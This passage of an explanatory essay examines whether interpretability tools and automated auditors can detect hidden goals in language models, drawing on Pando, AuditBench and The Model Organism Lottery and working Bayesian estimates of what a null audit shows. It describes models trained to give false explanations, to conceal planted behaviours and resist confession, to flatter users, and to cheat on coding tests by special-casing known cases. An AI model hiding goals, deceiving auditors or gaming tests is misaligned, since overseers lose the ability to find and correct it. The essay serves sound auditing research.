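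CLTs may also fail to recover the right steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model, built from simple logical operations, whose computation the researchers knew. The CLT replaced a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step effects, so it matched the toy model's behaviour but did not show the steps that produced it. Sparsity penalties can encourage this, because a shortcut may need fewer active features than the full chain. The paper also offers preliminary evidence from real language models, in which a CLT and separate transcoders for each layer sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

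Ameisen and colleagues had seen a mild version of the problem. In one prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders showed a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT merged into features at the first layer. This gives more reason to doubt the intermediate steps in the hidden-goal graphs than the involvement of the reward-model features, which the steering tests support independently.

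### Whether the tools add anything to examples

Even an accurate graph helps an auditor only if it reveals more than the model's answers do. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this on 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model. They trained the copies to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten listed attributes. The correct answers followed a hidden rule, a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the attributes.

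The researchers also trained a third of the models to explain their true rule and another third to give a false explanation that cited only irrelevant attributes. The rest had no training in explanation. This control matters because a tool can appear to uncover a secret that the model would have revealed if asked.

For each model, an auditor (itself a language model) saw ten questions with the model's answers, and sometimes the output of one tool. The auditor wrote a rule, and a second language model used it to predict the answers to the remaining 90 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over 240 models in each column. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two percentage points either way.

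| Information given to the auditor | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Examples and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

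Neither circuit tracing, which builds attribution graphs, nor SAE features gave a reliable benefit in any column. Asking the models to explain themselves worked best when they answered truthfully. When they didn't, the most useful tools were gradients, which measure how the model's preference for yes over no would change if its input changed slightly, and relevance patching, which refines the same idea. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching's lead over examples alone grew to about ten points.

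Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing the scores that several tools gave each attribute. Whether an attribute was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching and 19% for plain gradients, but no more than about 2% for SAE features and the logit lens. The logit lens converts activations from a model's middle layers directly into words, as if they came from its last layer. Which attribute was being scored accounted for nearly half the variation in the logit lens's scores.

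Every question lists all ten attributes, so a feature for a car's colour can be active whether or not colour affects the decision. The auditor needs to know the effect on the answer, which gradients measure. But when Zhong and colleagues also ranked SAE features by gradient, the scores still gave almost no information about which attributes mattered.

Zhong and colleagues' published comparison of scores does not cover circuit tracing, so its failure is harder to explain. The edges in an attribution graph measure effects, as gradients do, but only between the features that the transcoders have. Zhong and colleagues used ready-made transcoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma models, which may have lacked features for the newly trained rules. Lindsey and colleagues had trained their cross-layer transcoder on the model they were studying. The auditor, a language model, may also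 have made poor use of the output, because it had to infer a rule from a summary of ten graphs, whereas a person can study one for an hour.

Zhong and colleagues argue that because their setting is so simple, tools that fail in it are unlikely to solve harder audits. This is a reasonable concern about predicting decisions, but a rule for buying cars is not a hidden goal in the sense used here, because it applies to one kind of question and everything it depends on is already in the prompt. The reward-model feature was informative because it was active in chats that never mentioned reward models. A Pando model has no comparable concept for an SAE to find, so in that respect the test may be harder for SAEs than an audit for a broad goal.

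### Damage from training the test models

The Pando models may also have been poor test subjects. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the released models that had no training in explanation. Their score on a test of chat quality was 85.7% of the original Gemma's. Another language model could often tell their step-by-step maths solutions apart from the original's. In one example, a released model produced no explanation when the researchers tried to elicit one.

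Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models on the same rules using DPO, which recovered much of the lost quality. They ran nine interpretability tools on both versions and checked whether the models that improved most in quality also became easier to audit. They report a significant correlation for the logit lens, with changes in quality explaining about a quarter of the variation in how much the tool's accuracy changed. They do not claim that the loss of quality caused the tool's poor results.

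So damage may help explain why the logit lens did badly in Pando. Wang and colleagues did not show the same for circuit tracing or SAE features, and their finding is not a reason to dismiss results from those methods.

Repairing a model does not always make its hidden behavior easier to find. Wang and colleagues also trained medical models with hidden biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI auditor investigate 163 of them. A tool similar to the logit lens revealed more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality.

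SAE features and two other white-box methods helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering the model towards honesty made the auditor less successful at finding the age bias. When the auditor could only question a model, its success depended largely on how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. These models had not been trained to hide their biases, so questioning alone had a better chance of working on them than on the Anthropic model.

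## Whether finding nothing shows that there is no hidden goal

Suppose an auditor examines a model with all of these tools and finds no sign of a hidden goal. This is evidence that the model has none only to the extent that the audit would have found one. A developer who relies on the result when deciding whether to release the model is assuming four things:

1. The model represents the goal in a part of its computation that the tools cover.
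2. The tools separate the goal from everything else the model represents there.
3. The auditor tries inputs on which the goal shows up, and recognises it.
4. Auditors find goals that arose by accident about as often as they find goals that researchers planted.

### What the tools can miss

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model using a limited number of features. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that researchers there had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, someone who read every feature and found none about deceiving users would have checked about 3% of the concepts. The missing concepts are probably not a random sample, though, because an SAE learns common concepts more readily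 than rare ones. A goal that affects every conversation would be common, so an SAE would be less likely to miss it.

An SAE can also miss a concept because its activity is weak. In the SAE loss given earlier, a concept with a direction of its own contributes (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, where *a* is its true activity and *z* is the activity that the SAE assigns to it. If λ = 1 and *a* = 0.4, reconstructing the concept exactly gives a loss of 0.4, while setting *z* to 0 gives 0.16, the lowest possible loss. Zero is also the best value of *z* whenever *a* is below λ/2. Training then does not favor a feature for the concept, which remains only as a small part of the reconstruction error. But a weak influence can still decide an answer, as the reward-model features did when the model chose chocolate over vegetables for the soup.

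Even when the SAE has the right feature, its label may not reveal what the feature does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a hypothetical team that analyses the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour. The team finds that none of them causes deception and concludes that the model has become safer, but it never checked the features with harmless labels, which can also contribute to deception. An auditor could easily have missed feature 30277 in the Llama copy this way, because they would probably have labelled it "technical content".

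Attribution graphs add another uncertainty, because a mechanism missing from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may still exist in the model the CLT approximates. Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors report what they covered. For example, an auditor might report finding no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the model has no deception circuit.

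Examining everything would still leave some doubt. Barez and colleagues cite a series of studies of networks trained on group operations, a type of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation of the algorithm the networks had learned. A second team argued that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. These networks did a single, well-defined task, unlike a commercial language model. A capable enough model might also learn to arrange its computation in ways the tools miss.

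### Whether auditors notice what is there

*AuditBench* (February 2026) measured how often an automated auditor finds a planted behaviour. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them (synthetic documents or example conversations) and two methods of training the model not to confess. Some of the behaviours resemble hidden goals in the sense used here, such as steering conversations so that users become emotionally attached to the model. Others are closer to habits or triggered behaviours, such as flattering every user or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

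The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, another language model wrote a varied set of opening passages, the audited model continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant, and the agent read the results. When the agent had to write the passages itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

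SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The SAE tool showed the agent the most active features on 50 general prompts, so it might not reveal a behaviour confined to certain topics. Sometimes the agent failed to use evidence that the tool did show. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the known test cases. The SAE tool showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

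The main exception was a model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. For one version of this model, the agent exposed the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight when it also had SAE features. Features related to AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and the model's answers showed the bias. Two of the black-box tools did better, with 15 successes each.

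For the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, the difficulty was finding an input that revealed the behaviour. None of the white-box tools helped, but making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply did. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how it treated people from different companies. The agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it.

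A stronger agent or a human expert might have made better use of the same evidence, so these rates are not an upper limit for the tools. They are also not the success rates of complete audits, because the agent had to name ten candidate behaviours at the end of every run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent could never report that it had found nothing, even for a clean model, so the rates don't show how often an audit would correctly clear one.

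### How much a null result changes the odds

Bayes' rule shows how these rates affect the conclusion. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden goal. Let *h* be the hit rate, the probability that the audit finds a goal if there is one, and let *f* be the probability that it raises a false alarm on a clean model. Then:

P(goal, given that the audit found nothing) = *p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

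The following example is only illustrative, because nobody knows the right value of *p* and the example treats the AuditBench success rates as hit rates for audits that can end with nothing found. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal and that the audit never raises a false alarm. With a hit rate of 35.5%, it finds 35.5 of the 100 goals on average and misses 64.5. It also finds nothing in the 900 clean models. Of the 964.5 models that pass, 64.5 (6.7%) have a hidden goal.

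| Hit rate | Where the figure comes from | Chance of a hidden goal after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | Assumed starting point | 10% |
| 35.5% | *AuditBench*, chat alone | 6.7% |
| 58% | *AuditBench*, best black-box tool | 4.5% |
| 95% | Hypothetical | 0.6% |

Even the 58% audit only roughly halves the probability. If the starting probability were 50%, it would leave 30%.

False alarms weaken a null result further because fewer clean models pass. If the 58% audit also flagged 30% of clean models, the remaining probability of a hidden goal would be 6.3% instead of 4.5%. If the false-alarm rate equalled the hit rate, a null result would not change the probability.

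Repeating the audit may help less than it seems, because success can depend heavily on the behaviour. In AuditBench, with chat alone, the agent found one model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs across its four versions, but it rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. If each run had an independent 35.5% chance of finding any goal, 16 null results in a row would reduce the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to about 0.01%. Suppose instead that half of all hidden goals are each found in 71% of runs and the other half are never found. The average is still 35.5%, but about 5.3% of models with 16 null results would have a hidden goal, and more runs of the same kind would not lower this figure.

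### Whether planted goals are easier to find

The 58% success rate is an average over models trained in different ways. On models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, the best tool succeeded in about 85% of runs. The published averages imply a rate of about 31% on models that had learned from example conversations. In the illustrative example, finding nothing would leave a 1.7% chance of a hidden goal at the 85% rate and a 7.1% chance at the 31% rate. An auditor who wants to use either number must decide which kind of training the real model's history resembles, and it may resemble neither.

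There is evidence that planting a behaviour can make it artificially easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the differences between the two versions' activations over the first few words or word fragments of each text.

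Averaging over many texts isolates whatever the fine-tuning changed in all of them. Suppose the fine-tuning shifted the activations by 2 in a direction associated with cake on every text. Other differences vary between texts and mostly cancel out, while the shift of 2 remains in the average. If the shift had occurred on only one text in 100, the average would be 0.02, which would be much harder to notice.

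The researchers translated the average differences into words. They also added these differences to the model's activations as it generated text, which made its output resemble the fine-tuning data. They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the two versions. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

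Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the agent's average score no longer exceeded the score given for naming the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A hidden goal that arose during such training might therefore be much harder to find this way.

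Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of training more directly. They planted three harmless behaviours in models with about a billion weights: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They made 61 models using seven training methods. Six of the methods added the behaviour to a finished model, as most studies do. The seventh altered the data for one stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how an accidental behaviour might arise. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, because a more frequent behaviour would be easier to find regardless of how it was trained in.

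One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An automated investigator using it identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the behaviour had come from the altered original training. In the illustrative example, a null result would leave a 6.1% chance of a hidden goal at the first hit rate and a 9.0% chance at the second, so the second null result would be weak evidence that there was no hidden goal.

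Models that had learned a behaviour by imitating another model's answers were also hard to read, with an average of 16.3%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in a model, while training on another model's ordinary answers does not leave these traces. Their results on mixing in unrelated text were less consistent than those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, mixing made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two, and had little effect in four. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of their main results.

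The most successful methods in both studies needed the model from before fine-tuning, which an auditor may not have if a goal formed gradually over a long period of training.

The models in The Model Organism Lottery were small, and their behaviours were not hidden goals. A broad aim could be easier to find than a fondness for submarines, because it would influence many more answers. Training damaged some of the models discussed earlier, and such damage could also distort hit rates. No published study appears to have measured how often auditors find hidden goals that arose by accident. To measure this, researchers would need some other way of knowing which models had such goals.

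### Partial evidence or a reliable scan

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that researchers can't reliably show that a model has no deceptive mechanism. They would have to decide how much of the model they must understand before ruling one out, and even understanding 99% of it might not be enough. He thinks interpretability is better suited to showing that something is wrong than to ruling problems out.

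Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that people should not expect guarantees from any field of safety research, but that finding deceptive AI with even moderate reliability would be very helpful. He recommends combining several imperfect methods, since one may catch what another misses.

Adding a second method helps more if it finds goals that the first one misses. The 58% black-box audit leaves a 4.5% chance of a hidden goal. A white-box tool that finds 20% of goals might then also find nothing. The chance stays at 4.5% if the tool finds only goals that the audit would have found anyway, falls to 3.6% if the two methods succeed independently, and falls to 2.4% if the tool finds only goals that the audit misses. AuditBench gives some reason to expect overlap, because two black-box tools beat SAEs even on the model where SAEs helped most.

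*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how, by December 2025, Nanda's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards specific safety problems, measuring progress on tasks whose results researchers can check. This approach could find hidden goals more often, but it gives up on the complete understanding that might have ruled one out directly.

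Amodei expects more from interpretability. He wants a tool like a brain scan for AI that would have a high probability of detecting many types of problem, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He argues mainly that auditors need to look inside a model because a deceptive model's answers are unreliable evidence about whether it is deceptive. He also cites recent progress in tracing circuits and the success of the teams that audited Anthropic's model with the hidden goal. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and wrote that Anthropic aimed for "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

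Even if that aim were met, a null result might not be conclusive. A tool that found 51% of hidden goals would find most of them, but in the illustrative example, a model with a null result would still have a 5.2% chance of having one. With a 95% hit rate, that chance would be 0.6%. The auditing teams' success is also weaker support than it first appears, because it depended on access to the training data. Amodei made his forecast before AuditBench and The Model Organism Lottery appeared, so it does not account for their results.

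Some researchers have suggested that if they understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part without having to prove that a hidden goal is absent from the rest, because any deceptive mechanism there would have no effect. Current tools are far from this, as Ameisen and colleagues found when they ran a small model with a CLT in place of its MLP layers. Even a much closer replacement could carry over a harmful mechanism if researchers had mislabelled some of its features.

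A better argument for Amodei's view is that benchmarks may underrate white-box tools. Developers put far more effort into shaping how a commercial model talks than researchers put into a model organism. A commercial model's answers may therefore reveal less about its goals, while its activations may still represent them. AuditBench offers a limited test of this, because one of its two methods for preventing confessions was more effective than the other. Among models that had learned from example conversations, the more effective method removed most of the advantage of the best black-box tools. But white-box tools did no better on these models. Adding one lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone.
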